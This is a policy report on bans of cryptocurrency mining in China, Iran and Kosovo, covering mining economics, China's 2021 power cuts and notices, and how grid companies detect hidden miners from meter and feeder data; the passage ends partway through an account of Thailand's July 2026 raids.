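# Bans on cryptocurrency mining as precedents for policing distributed computing

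## What cryptocurrency mining is and why states banned it

Cryptocurrency mining means running computers to maintain a digital currency's transaction record in return for newly issued coins. No bank runs Bitcoin, the oldest and largest of these currencies, and anyone with a suitable machine and electricity can mine it, whether in a warehouse, a school basement or a kitchen. In 2021 China banned mining nationwide and Iran suspended it twice, and Kosovo banned it around the end of that year. All three governments then had to find machines that their owners could hide, move or switch off.

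### Proof of work, machines and pools

A currency without a bank needs another way to establish which payments happened and in what order, or an owner could spend the same coin twice. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that founded the currency, proposed a chain of records in which adding each link requires computing effort. A miner bundles recent payments into a block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs it all through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a fixed-length number with no visible pattern. The block counts only if the result falls below a threshold set by the network's rules. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again, trillions of times a second. Whoever finds a valid result first adds the block and collects the reward, and everyone else can check the result with a single calculation. Under this rule, called proof of work,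 a cheat who wanted to alter an old payment would have to redo the work for that block and every block after it.

Hashrate is the number of these attempts that a machine, a country or the whole network makes per second. A single mining machine makes about 100 terahashes per second (TH/s), and a terahash is 10^12 attempts. The hashrate of a country or network is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and an exahash is 10^18 attempts. In September 2025 the Bitcoin network passed 1,000 EH/s on a seven-day average, according to *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (Harper and Farahani, 2025), written for the mining company Luxor.

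The network resets its threshold every 2,016 blocks, roughly every two weeks, so that blocks keep arriving about ten minutes apart, as Luxor's *Hashprice* explains. Adding machines therefore divides the same number of coins among more of them. If a ban stopped half the network's machines and nobody replaced them, the puzzle would become half as hard at the next resets, and each remaining machine would earn twice as many coins, including any still running secretly in the country with the ban.

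Early miners used GPUs, graphics processors that can carry out many kinds of parallel calculation. In 2012 manufacturers released the first Bitcoin ASICs, chips built only for Bitcoin's mining calculation. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, which underlies a widely used estimate of Bitcoin's electricity demand, ASICs are orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than earlier hardware. Bitcoin miners soon stopped using GPUs, but miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, continued to use them because Ethereum was designed to suit GPUs until it abandoned proof of work in September 2022 (George, Han and Salvo, 2026, *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*). A Bitcoin ASIC that can no longer mine is nearly worthless, while a GPU's owner can still use it for another coin, graphics or AI models.

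A lone miner with a 110 TH/s machine in a 1,000 EH/s network would find a block about once in 170 years. Miners therefore join a mining pool, which combines the work of many machines and divides the reward in proportion to what each contributes. The pool hands out tasks and receives partial results over the internet, so its operator sees the network address from which each miner connects. Most of what researchers know about the geography of mining comes from these addresses. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, used data from four pools with about 37% of Bitcoin's hashrate and estimated China's share of the world total at 75.5% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, before the ban. Iran ranked fifth in April 2021, with 4.6%. These shares hold for the whole network only if the other 63% of the hashrate was distributed in much the same way.

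### Why the electricity price decides the place

Miners call their revenue per unit of hashrate the hashprice, and usually quote it in dollars per day for one petahash per second (PH/s), which is 1,000 TH/s. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives the formula: take the new coins and transaction fees in each block, multiply by the number of blocks a day, divide by the network's hashrate, and multiply by the price of a bitcoin. No individual miner has much influence over any of these quantities. The miner's own daily result is then

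profit = (hashprice × hashrate) − (electricity used × price per kilowatt-hour)

before the cost of the machine, rent and repairs.

Take one machine that draws 3.3 kilowatts (kW), and assume that it spends 30 joules on each terahash, a middling efficiency for equipment a few years old. It then delivers 110 TH/s, or 0.11 PH/s, and uses 79.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. According to Harper, Dorey and colleagues (2026), in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*, the hashprice opened August 2026 at $31.63 and closed the month at $39.33. The machine's revenue accordingly rose from $3.48 to $4.33 a day. What the owner kept depended on the tariff:

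| Electricity price per kWh | Daily bill | Daily profit, start of August 2026 | Daily profit, end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $7.92 | −$4.44 | −$3.59 |
| $0.05 | $3.96 | −$0.48 | $0.37 |
| $0.01 | $0.79 | $2.69 | $3.53 |
| Unpaid | $0 | $3.48 | $4.33 |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance assumes that miners worldwide pay an average of five cents per kilowatt-hour, and at that price this machine roughly breaks even. At ten cents it runs at a clear loss. It makes a steady profit if the electricity is heavily subsidised or the miner bypasses the meter. CryptoPotato's *Legacy Bitcoin Miners Face Cash Crunch* reports a similar finding by the investment firm CoinShares for early 2026, when the hashprice was $28 to $30. Owners of mid-generation machines lost cash unless their power cost less than about five cents.

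An old mining machine running on unpaid power can earn more than a newer one whose owner pays for electricity. At the start of August, a machine with the same power draw but twice the efficiency would have made $3.00 a day after paying five cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the old machine made on unpaid power. By the end of the month, it would have made slightly more, at $4.69 against $4.33. Equipment that a law-abiding company has written off can therefore still be profitable where someone else pays for the electricity.

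The same calculation gives a rough idea of how soon inspectors must find a machine for confiscation to deter its owner. Suppose the old machine costs $500 second-hand (an invented but plausible price). Running on unpaid power, at the hashprice of early August, it earns that back in about 144 days. An owner who fears only the loss of the machine will stop if he expects inspectors sooner than that. If he expects them later, he expects to profit by continuing. Fines or prison would change the calculation.

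China's own miners responded strongly to electricity prices, relocating a large part of the national industry within months every year. During the rainy season, when hydropower was plentiful and cheap, they moved their equipment from Xinjiang in the north-west to Sichuan in the south-west. By Rauchs's figures, Sichuan's share of Chinese hashrate rose from 14.9% at the start of the 2020 wet season to 61.1% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6% at its lowest.

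### What a site needs and what outsiders can see

Mining requires only machines, steady power, cooling, and an internet connection. Because the hardware costs money whether or not it runs, owners want it on around the clock. The economist Alex de Vries told Tully (2022), in *Bitcoin mining is being banned in countries across the globe*, that miners have no incentive to shut down at peak hours, or at all.

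Mining machines can be cooled simply, often with just fans and open air, so a shed can house them. Engineers measure a data centre's overhead, such as cooling, by dividing the electricity the whole site uses by the electricity its computers use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance assumes a ratio of 1.10 for mining sites, within a range of 1.01 to 1.20, compared with 1.8 or more for most data centres. Mining also needs little internet bandwidth, because the machine and its pool exchange only short messages. A mobile-phone signal is enough for a small site.

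Mining leaves traces. The electricity company can see demand that hardly varies between noon and midnight, which gives a load factor (average use divided by peak use) close to 1. If the miner has bypassed the meter, the company can still compare the power it sends into a local line with the total its customers' meters record. Engineers call the difference, after subtracting expected technical losses, the feeder balance. Neighbours hear the fans, and an internet provider may recognise traffic to a known pool. The pool has the address, and customs officers may have a record of the machines.

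These traces are more useful for finding large sites than small ones. A hall with 10,000 such machines draws 33 megawatts and needs its own substation, so its electricity supplier will know about it. Ten machines draw 33 kW, which would not be unusual for a workshop or a cold store. One machine draws about as much as a large electric heater, but it also runs in summer, when heaters are seldom used. Over a year it uses roughly 29,000 kWh, several times what most households consume. The evidence for a small site is therefore mostly statistical, and someone still has to inspect the site in person.

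### What China, Iran and Kosovo prohibited

In May 2021 a financial committee of China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it would "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour", as translated in the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. The State Council gave financial risk and speculation as the reasons. Energy became a main reason on 24 September, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning body, published a notice against mining. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) lists the notice's grounds as high electricity use, high carbon emissions and little benefit to the economy. The notice prohibited new projects and tightened control over existing ones. In October the NDRC said it would add mining to its list of industries to abandon, according to Global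 Times' *China's top economic planner to list cryptocurrency mining as abandoned industry* (2021). Later writers tend to merge the two motives. George and colleagues, for example, attribute the May decision to mining's carbon footprint, which fits the September notice better.

Iran licensed cryptocurrency miners but temporarily shut them down when the grid ran short of electricity. After rolling blackouts in May 2021, the government imposed a four-month moratorium, and on 28 December it ordered a second shutdown until mid-March. Tully reports that officials estimated mining used 3 to 4% of the electricity on the national grid. He adds that well over 60% of production was illegal, some of it in kitchens and some on an industrial scale, but he does not explain how anyone arrived at that figure.

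According to Tully, Kosovo's government announced its ban on 31 December 2021 as part of a 60-day state of emergency over energy. Outages at its coal plants had forced the country to buy expensive energy abroad, and imports made up about 40% of its energy. Mining was especially common in the north, where many Serb residents reject the state's authority and did not pay for electricity, which in effect put them in the bottom row of the table above.

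### Bans, licences and theft

These cases involve three kinds of legal rule. A ban on mining forbids the activity itself, whoever pays for the power. China's September notice is a ban of this kind, and it defines mining by the equipment used. *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (China Justice Observer, 2021) summarizes the definition as the use of special "mining machines" to calculate and produce virtual currency. A licensing rule makes it an offence to mine without the required papers. A law against stealing electricity applies equally to miners and everyone else.

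Hidden mining here means any mining that breaches a ban or lacks a required licence, whether or not the miner pays for the electricity. A miner who pays his full bill is not stealing, but he still breaks the ban if he mines in China after September 2021. In Iran, he can mine legally only if he has a licence, and only outside the months when mining is prohibited. A miner who bypasses the meter commits theft everywhere, including in places that welcome miners.

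Governments can also leave mining fully or partly legal and change what it costs. In November 2021 the NDRC said it would consider punitive tariffs for people who mined on cheap household electricity (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*). Such a tariff directly reduces mining profits, but only for people whose electricity use is accurately metered.

Officials seldom separate these categories when they announce results. A total of seized machines may combine sites that broke a ban with sites that lacked a licence or stole their power. An electricity company's figure for stolen energy omits hidden miners who pay for their power and includes many customers who have never mined. Tully's 60% for Iran refers to illegal production, not to the share of miners who stole electricity. A country can report large numbers against theft while stopping few of the miners who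 pay their bills.

Bitcoin machines are relatively easy to police in one respect, because they have a single use and run day and night to make a profit. George and colleagues point out that AI computing also needs power around the clock but runs on versatile hardware, which its owners can put to other work. The mining bans first raised the question of whether a state can limit computing when its owners can spread it across many small sites, and governments will face that question again if they ever set limits on AI computing.

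## How China closed its large mines in 2021

China shut down most of its large mines in about a month, mainly by cutting off their electricity. The central government set the direction on 21 May 2021, provincial governments wrote the orders, and power companies carried them out. A national rule on mining appeared only in September, after the main closures.

### A month of provincial orders

Inner Mongolia began putting pressure on miners in 2020. On 24 August its industry department told the regional grid company, Inner Mongolia Power Group, that 21 mining farms should lose their discounted electricity. The Block's *Bitcoin mining farms in China's Inner Mongolia region are set to face higher electricity prices* (2020) names Bitmain and Ebang, two makers of mining machines, and the state-owned China Telecom among the operators. In February 2021 the regional government published draft guidelines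 against new mines but allowed existing ones to continue, according to George and colleagues, who also date the main orders that followed.

The State Council committee's statement of 21 May committed the government to a crackdown but left the details to others. The social network Weibo and the search engine Baidu began censoring search results about cryptocurrency, and the provinces drew up their own rules. Inner Mongolia acted first, releasing eight measures on 25 May to "resolutely Crack Down on and Punish" mining. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) reported that one region had proposed tough penalties for companies involved in cryptocurrency, shortly after opening a platform where the public could report them.

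On 9 June officials in Xinjiang, where miners relied mostly on coal power, ordered mining at industrial plants to stop. Three days later Yunnan's Energy Bureau said it would cut the power supply to miners and shut down any firm that broke the new rules.

Both provinces had another reason to act. Under a policy called "dual control", Beijing sets each province targets for total energy use and for energy use per unit of output. On 3 June the NDRC gave nine provinces, including Xinjiang and Yunnan, its most serious warning for missing these targets. Mines use a lot of electricity and employ few people, so closing them was probably one of the less disruptive ways to catch up. The dates alone do not show how far the two provincial governments were following the crackdown and how far they were trying to meet their energy targets.

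Sichuan was slower to act. It had cheap hydropower to sell, the rainy season was beginning, and some miners apparently expected lenient treatment. On 18 June its Development and Reform Commission and Energy Bureau issued a joint notice ordering local electricity companies to "screen, clean up and terminate" mining projects and stop supplying them immediately, and barring local authorities from approving new ones. According to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021), officials had found 26 suspected projects and would close those they confirmed as mines. Hong Kong Free Press, however, reported that the province had ordered 26 mines to close and given power companies until Sunday 20 June to disconnect every mine. Chinese media reported that the electricity went off across the province at midnight that day.

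Working groups of officials also visited the sites to make sure owners shut down and removed their machines, according to a former miner interviewed by the news agency AFP, whose report Hong Kong Free Press carried. He did not mention confiscation, and owners who kept their machines could sell them, store them or send them abroad.

The state tabloid Global Times claimed that, with the Sichuan closures, more than 90% of the country's Bitcoin mining capacity had been shut down. Twenty-six projects in one province could not account for so much, so the figure must include earlier closures elsewhere. It is also close to the four main provinces' share of Chinese mining before the ban, so someone may have reached it by assuming that every mine there had obeyed, without counting the machines that had stopped.

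### Why disconnection was quick

Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan together had about 90% of China's Bitcoin hashrate, so four provincial governments could reach nearly the whole industry. The timing of their orders also gave miners little chance to relocate within China. George and colleagues calculate that Sichuan and Yunnan held 63% of the national hashrate in the wet summer months and 30% in the dry winter. Miners who made the usual summer move to Sichuan after Xinjiang's order of 9 June could mine for at most 11 more days.

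In each province, the power companies already had most of the information they needed to find the large mines. When a mine is big enough to need its own substation, its supplier has a contract, a meter and an engineer who knows where the site is. Inner Mongolia's 2020 list had 21 farms, and Sichuan's list had 26 projects. The lists may have been incomplete, but companies that serve millions of customers could have handled even several times as many sites.

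Disconnection also avoids much of the work of ordinary law enforcement. The power company can stop a mine from earning by opening a switch, without entering the building or establishing who owns the machines or how many there are. The power companies were under state control, so a provincial government could instruct them to do this. The mine's operator can install generators, but few miners could bear the cost for long when their profit depends on a difference of a few cents per kilowatt-hour.

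The method had two weaknesses, even against large sites. First, a supplier can see how much power a customer uses, but not what it is used for. Second, some mines had registered as data centres or cloud-computing firms, and local governments had given them tax reductions and cheap electricity under those names. This may be why Sichuan called its 26 projects "suspected" mines.

The other weakness was power from outside the main grid. Sichuan has many small dams, and a mine beside one can take electricity directly from the turbine. Sichuan was the only one of the four provinces where George and colleagues found no fall in electricity use after the ban. They suggest that mines powered directly by dams and the province's early leniency could both help explain this. They have no direct count of mines at small dams, so they can't say how much each contributed.

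### The decline before the ban

China's share of world mining was already much smaller before the closures than many people believed. In June 2021 the AFP report still put it at nearly 80%, but according to Rauchs it had fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. Over the same period the United States' share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%. Their combined gains equal about two thirds of the share that China lost.

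Measuring the ban's effect from the 2019 peak therefore overstates it by 29.5 percentage points, because China's share had already fallen by that much before the State Council committee's statement. The April figure comes from a sample of pools, but it can be checked independently against the hashrate of the whole network, which is public. George and colleagues point out that this total dropped after the ban by about as much as the pool data had attributed to China.

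China's share could have fallen without miners leaving the country, however. If Chinese hashrate had stayed constant, the world total would have needed to grow by 64% to reduce the share from 75.5% to 46%. If the total grew by more than that, mining in China expanded while its share fell. George and colleagues found no sign that electricity use in the mining provinces was falling relative to other provinces before May 2021, and exports of mining machines had not started to rise unusually either. That fits growth abroad better than a large departure from China. Inner Mongolia's measures of 2020 and early 2021 may have discouraged some investment, but the shares don't distinguish that effect from the attraction of cheap power elsewhere.

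### The September notices

On 24 September 2021 the Chinese authorities published two notices, one on trading virtual currency and one on mining it. The People's Bank of China and nine other bodies issued the first, the *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* (No. 237), dated 15 September. It mentions mining only in a passage about monitoring, which commits the authorities to better technology for tracking how people mine, trade and exchange virtual currency. The NDRC and ten other bodies issued the mining notice, 发改运行〔2021〕1283号 (No. 1283), dated 3 September.

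Journalists disagreed about whether No. 1283 was a ban. Cyprus Mail (2021) reported that China was "banning crypto mining nationwide", while CoinDesk (2021) wrote that the notice did not outlaw mining completely and gave existing projects time to leave. They differed because the notice treats new and existing mines separately. It immediately prohibits new projects in any form. It sets out an accelerated but orderly exit for existing ones, with a timetable, and calls for local officials to deal with the resulting disputes over jobs and loans. The main mining provinces had already ordered their power cuts in May and June, so by September this transition period mattered less than it might have.

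Under No. 1283, the central government coordinates the crackdown, each province takes overall responsibility for its own territory, and cities and counties do the work. This does not support CoinDesk's report that the notice moved full control from provincial and city governments to the central government. The central government did give local officials a reason to cooperate. According to Xinhua, the ban on new mines became one of the criteria for judging how well they saved energy.

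Some large mines evidently remained after June 2021, including some that belonged to the state. Bloomberg (2021) reported that in November the Communist Party's disciplinary body announced the expulsion of Xiao Yi, a former provincial official in Jiangxi, whom it accused of taking bribes and using his position to bring in mining companies. In the same month, according to Ouyang, the NDRC told reporters that it would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned organisations that mined.

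### Cutting off power and raising its price

Notice No. 1283 made the provinces' main method, cutting off electricity, national policy. Suppliers must check that new applications for electricity are not for mines, and they may not supply existing mines. The notice specifically bars small hydropower companies from selling to miners through the grid or over a dedicated line, according to China Justice Observer. That rule addresses the gap that Sichuan's dams had left, although inspectors still have to find the dedicated lines. Mines also lose access to the wholesale power market, tax advantages and bank loans.

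Despite this ban on supply, the notice sets a surcharge on electricity for mines, which applies while an existing project is being phased out. The surcharge is at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour, and provinces may charge more. Inner Mongolia chose 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan. Businesses in those provinces ordinarily pay about 0.6 to 0.8 yuan for electricity. When Zhejiang announced a surcharge of 0.5 yuan in 2022, some people wondered whether the government had changed its mind about the ban. The authorities in Hangzhou, the provincial capital, explained that it was a penalty and "not a green light", Forkast reported.

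The surcharge varies widely between provinces. At the exchange rate in that report, the machine in the earlier example would cost about $3.75 more a day to run under the national minimum and about $25 more under Sichuan's rate. But the surcharge doesn't affect miners whom the power company mistakes for ordinary customers.

Guizhou dealt with part of this problem by charging for past electricity use. According to Forkast, its Development and Reform Commission announced a rate of 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour for all the power a newly discovered mine had used since it began operating. Suppose inspectors found the example machine after 144 days, when its owner had just recovered an assumed purchase price of $500. The bill would come to about 22,800 yuan, or $3,600, which is seven times what he would lose if they only confiscated the machine. A back-dated charge can therefore deter a miner who expects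 inspectors to come late, which confiscation alone can't do. The charge works best against miners who pay their electricity bills, because the supplier has their meter readings. If a miner bypassed the meter, somebody would have to estimate his consumption.

### Data centres, contracts and the industrial catalogue

No. 1283 deals differently with mines disguised as data centres. It orders a search of big-data parks and high-tech zones, forbids mining under the name of a data centre, and requires data-centre operators to sign a promise not to mine. Shanghai put this into practice in June 2022. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022), a notice about these pledges, told operators to check their own sites and those of their subsidiaries immediately, and to stop any mining they found, including mining by their customers. They had until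 25 June to return a stamped pledge. The city would enter the pledge, and whether the company kept it, in its public credit records. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and credit sanctions.

Signing the pledge makes the operator answerable for what customers do with rented machines, which the operator can find out more easily than the power company can. A legitimate data centre also has more to lose than a miner in a shed, because its ordinary business depends on its reputation and its electricity price. However, a signed pledge does not reveal hidden mines, and it has little effect on someone who never registered as a data centre.

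No. 1283 ranks below a law or a formal administrative regulation, and it did not make mining by an individual a crime. Courts still gave it considerable force by refusing to uphold mining contracts. In a case the Supreme People's Court published as a model in February 2023, a company claimed 5.3 million yuan for mining income lost in power failures at the site that hosted its machines. A Beijing court declared the hosting contract void and dismissed the claim. In a smaller dispute over three faulty machines bought for 62,000 yuan in October 2021, a court in Jingyan County, Sichuan, cancelled the sale and ordered the parties to return the machines and the money.

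These decisions make it risky to mine on someone else's premises, since a host who fails to provide the service may owe the machine's owner nothing for the lost income. Going to court can also expose the mine to the authorities. After another mining dispute, a Beijing court alerted Sichuan's Development and Reform Commission, and the authorities demolished the sites involved. A miner who runs his own machines in his own building avoids both risks because he needs no hosting contract.

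The last part of the 2021 policy was the NDRC's catalogue of industries to encourage, restrict or eliminate. Investors may not put money into industries marked for elimination, and banks must try to recover their loans to them. The commission later added cryptocurrency mining to that group but, as Forkast noted, set no date by which it had to end.

### The notice of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 the central bank and seven other bodies, including the NDRC, issued a new notice on virtual currencies, Yinfa [2026] No. 42. Liao, Xia and colleagues, lawyers who analysed the change, confirm that it repealed No. 237, the September 2021 notice on trading. No. 1283, the notice on mining from the same month, remained in force, and the new notice relies on it.

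The one clause on mining requires provincial governments to "comprehensively review, investigate, and shut down existing virtual currency mining projects" and to prohibit new ones, according to MEXC's *Full Text* (2026), an English translation on a cryptocurrency exchange's website. Officials evidently still expected to find mines more than four years after the power cuts. Each province remains fully responsible for its own territory, under the NDRC's direction. The clause does not mention the orderly exit that existing mines had under No. 1283, though provinces must still follow that notice.

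The clause also forbids manufacturers of mining machines to sell them or provide related services within China. China Justice Observer's summary of the 2021 notice contains no such rule. A limit on sales could affect small miners whom a power company would never notice, because the industry has few suppliers. George and colleagues report that Bitmain alone made 70% of the world's Bitcoin mining machines in 2018. But the rule does not stop manufacturers from exporting, and it does not cover machines that Chinese miners already own or buy second-hand from one another.

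## Finding hidden miners from electricity data

Chinese provinces could close large mines quickly in 2021 because the power companies already knew where most of them were. To find small ones, a power company has to search the records of millions of ordinary customers. If a mine's electricity passes through a meter, the company can look for customers who use too much power, too steadily, for the type of home or business they claim to have. If the miner has bypassed the meter, the records show only that electricity is missing, and engineers have to work out where the miner tapped the line.

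China needed the first method because its ban also covers miners who pay for their electricity. Thailand and Malaysia, which both announced large seizures in July 2026, could use the second method because they were looking for stolen electricity.

### Metered mines

Engineers measure how steadily a customer uses power with the load factor:

load factor = average power over a period ÷ highest power in that period

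Suppose a home uses 400 kWh in a 30-day month, and its demand peaks at 5 kW when someone cooks while the water heater is on. Its demand averages 0.56 kW, so its load factor is 0.11, compared with nearly 1 for a mining machine.

Ten machines of 3.3 kW each draw 33 kW and use about 24,000 kWh over the month. The table shows how the readings change when an owner installs the machines in that home or in a small factory. The factory, also invented, draws 500 kW for 16 hours on each of 22 working days and 50 kW the rest of the time.

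| Site | Monthly use (kWh) | Peak (kW) | Lowest draw (kW) | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 400 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Home with one machine | 2,776 | 8.3 | 3.4 | 0.46 |
| Home with ten machines | 24,160 | 38 | 33.1 | 0.88 |
| Factory | 194,400 | 500 | 50 | 0.54 |
| Factory with ten machines | 218,160 | 533 | 83 | 0.57 |

Ten machines raise the home's consumption sixtyfold, which any billing clerk would notice. The owner would probably have drawn attention even earlier, when he had to ask the electricity company for a larger connection, because a single-phase supply of 230 volts and 100 amps delivers only 23 kW.

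In the factory, the same machines add 12% to the bill, which a good month for orders could also do, and barely change the load factor. The lowest power draw is a better clue because it rises by two thirds, from 50 to 83 kW, at hours when the factory should be nearly idle. But a new cold room or a small night shift would also raise it, and the company can see the rise only if it has readings from before the machines arrived. It has none for a tenant who brings the machines on the first day.

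A single mining machine in a home is harder to detect than the table suggests. It multiplies this household's consumption by seven, but a family with electric heating in winter or several air conditioners in summer can use just as much. Readings from a mild month would usually distinguish the two, because a mining machine keeps drawing power when little heating or cooling is needed.

The type of meter determines what the company can detect. A traditional meter that someone reads once a month gives a total but not a peak, so the company can't calculate a load factor. It could still find the home with ten machines from the total. To find the machines in the factory, it would need a smart meter that records consumption every 15 or 30 minutes.

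### Methods from Chinese grid companies

Notice No. 1283 required Chinese electricity suppliers to stop serving cryptocurrency mines, so they had to identify miners who bought power as another type of customer. Engineers at the state grid companies have published several methods for detecting cannabis growers, vehicle charging points and abnormal customers in general. These studies show what a supplier could do with its meter readings, but they don't measure how well the methods detect miners.

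The nearest parallel to a mine is indoor cannabis growing, which also needs a lot of electricity on a regular pattern. For *基于居民用户用电行为分析的室内大麻种植检测* (2022), Mao, Chen and colleagues, who included engineers from grid companies in Jiangxi, Hunan and Ningxia, built a growing room in a laboratory to generate electricity readings. They broke the readings down into repeating cycles, such as lamps switching on and off every day. They then compared the strength of each cycle with its strength in ordinary homes, using relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution differs from another. When they tested the method on readings from Irish households, it correctly excluded normal homes.

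That test is informative about false alarms among Irish households but less so about detection, because the growing data were simulated. A supplier could use the same comparison to look for mining, which would stand out because its electricity use has almost no daily cycle, but it would need readings from real mines to learn how well this worked.

Another approach is to check whether a customer's electricity use fits the category it is registered under. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the identification of abnormal electricity consumption behavior of charging piles*, did this for vehicle charging points served by the grid company in Putian, Fujian. They took readings every 15 minutes, grouped the daily curves by shape and compared them with a standard charging curve. Vehicles charge quickly at first and then slowly, which could cause mistakes, so the researchers also counted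 how often the slope of each curve changed. The method identified customers whose use did not look like charging. A mine registered as a charging station would presumably fail the same check, because its electricity use is almost constant throughout the day.

*Research on Abnormal Power User Identification Model Based on Power Big Data Mining* (Zheng, Ma and Huang, 2025) describes a more general approach taken at the grid company in Qingpu, a district of Shanghai. A neural network trained on the amount and type of each customer's electricity use over time separated normal from abnormal customers. Abnormal use is a much wider category than mining, though, so an inspector would still have to find out what made each customer unusual.

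### Rare miners and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when miners are rare. Suppose that 500 of an electricity company's million metered customers are miners, and that its software detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These rates are invented, but they would be good ones. The software would flag 475 miners and 9,995 customers who are not mining. Only about 4.5% of the alerts would be correct, so inspectors would visit about 22 addresses for each mine they found.

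Reducing false alerts helps more than detecting the last few miners. If the software flagged 0.1% of innocent customers instead of 1%, there would be about 1,000 false alerts, and nearly a third of all alerts would be correct. If it detected every miner but still flagged 1% of innocent customers, the share of correct alerts would rise only slightly, to 4.8%.

Published scores can therefore be misleading. *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection and Prevention System for IIoT Smart Metering Networks* (2025) lists results from earlier work on unusual electricity use, including a detection rate of 94% and accuracies of 99.58% and 99.6%, mostly on public datasets. Accuracy is the share of customers that a model classifies correctly, so in the example above, a model that labelled every customer innocent would be 99.95% accurate and would find no mines. In *Application of Statistics and Big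 Data Thinking in Identificating Electricity Theft*, Hu (2024) gives the extreme imbalance between thieves and honest customers as one reason companies identify thieves poorly.

The number of inspectors then becomes the main limit. If ten teams each visited five addresses a day, they would need about 210 working days to check the 10,470 alerts. If they went in random order, a flagged miner would wait an average of 147 calendar days for a visit. The old machine in the earlier example, with a heavily subsidised tariff of one cent per kilowatt-hour, would take 186 days to earn back its assumed price of $500 at the hashprice of early August 2026, so the average flagged miner would lose money. With the same software but only two teams, the average wait would be about two years, and mining would be profitable.

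A company can improve these odds by ranking customers instead of flagging them. *Identification of Abnormal Power Consumption Behavior* (Guo, Ren et al., 2026) describes a model that ranks customers by how much their electricity use differs from that of similar customers, so that inspectors need to check only the most abnormal. This would work well for finding ten machines in a home, but ten machines in a factory would probably rank far below many legitimate businesses with unusual electricity use.

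Companies can also require two signs of mining before they send anyone. If a second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 451 miners and about 100 innocent customers would remain. In practice the mistakes would be related. For example, a cold store uses a lot of power steadily, so it could fail both a check on the amount and a check on the load factor. Evidence from outside the electricity system, such as a connection to a mining pool's network address, would be closer to an independent check.

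### Stolen power and the feeder balance

A miner who bypasses the meter leaves no unusual bill, but the electricity he takes adds to the remainder in the feeder balance of his local line:

remainder = electricity sent into the line − total on customers' meters − expected technical losses

Technical losses are the energy that cables and transformers turn into heat. A large loss beyond that suggests theft but doesn't prove it. *EnThM* (Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury, 2026), which proposes checking meter readings at successive levels of the grid, lists other reasons why electricity goes unrecorded. A power company may fail to document electricity that a customer used lawfully, or misjudge how much unmetered street lights and advertising displays use.

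Engineers can search much more precisely at a single transformer than across a whole line. In an invented example, a company sends 1,000,000 kWh into a line in a month. Customers' meters record 926,000 kWh, and engineers expect to lose 50,000 kWh as heat. The remaining 24,000 kWh is about what ten mining machines use, but only 2.4% of the total. If technical losses were actually 7.4% rather than the expected 5%, they would account for the whole gap without any theft.

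Now suppose that each transformer on the line has its own meter. Most of them balance, but one that serves 80 homes received 58,000 kWh, while the homes' meters recorded 32,000 kWh and the expected technical losses were 2,000 kWh. The remainder is still 24,000 kWh, but it is now 41% of the electricity supplied, far too much to be an error in the estimate of losses. The engineers now have to search only 80 homes instead of thousands of buildings.

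Once engineers have traced a loss to a transformer, they can find the building responsible by measuring the current in each building's supply cable and comparing it with the meter reading. Statistical methods can shorten this step. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines two of them. The first looks for customers whose recorded consumption rises and falls with the unexplained loss on their line. If a thief has altered his meter to record only half his use, the loss will tend to rise whenever his recorded use rises. The second looks for customers whose daily pattern of use differs from everyone else's. The paper reports good results on Irish smart-meter data.

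This combination is better suited to altered meters than to a complete bypass, in which the miner's consumption never reaches the meter. Mining is also harder to detect this way because its constant load produces a constant loss, which does not correlate with anything. But few kinds of household theft continue at the same level all night, so an unexplained loss that stays the same from hour to hour would be a reason to suspect mining before anyone had entered a building.

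The feeder balance also greatly reduces false alarms. In the earlier example, one customer in 2,000 was a miner, whereas at least one of the 80 homes on the unbalanced transformer is probably stealing electricity. A detector that flags 1% of innocent customers would wrongly flag, on average, fewer than one of those homes. No comparable check exists for miners who pay, because all the electricity they use is metered and the line balances.

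The main obstacle is cost, since the company needs a meter at every transformer. Malaysia was still running a pilot in November 2025, according to The Star's *Billions lost to Bitcoin farms* (2025). Banerjee and colleagues consider a separate proposal to meter electricity twice impractical because of its high cost. They propose a method that uses each level of the grid to check the readings of the level below. They tested it on benchmark consumption data, so the results don't show how it would perform on a working grid with missing readings and outdated customer lists.

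### Thailand's raids of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, in an operation called Silent Volt, Thai officers searched two warehouses and five homes and offices of suspected investors and operators in Samut Sakhon and Nakhon Pathom, two provinces near Bangkok. They seized about 1,900 mining machines from the warehouses. The Department of Special Investigation (DSI), which handles complex crimes, carried out the operation with the Provincial Electricity Authority (PEA), the state supplier for most of the country outside Bangkok.

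According to Thai Examiner, the case began when PEA engineers in Nakhon Pathom noticed unusual consumption at several warehouses. Someone had connected the sites to the 22-kilovolt distribution system on the high-voltage side of the transformers, so almost none of the electricity passed through PEA's meters. The PEA governor said that a mine with about 2,000 machines would normally owe around 22 million baht a month, while these warehouses paid 10,000 to 25,000 baht.

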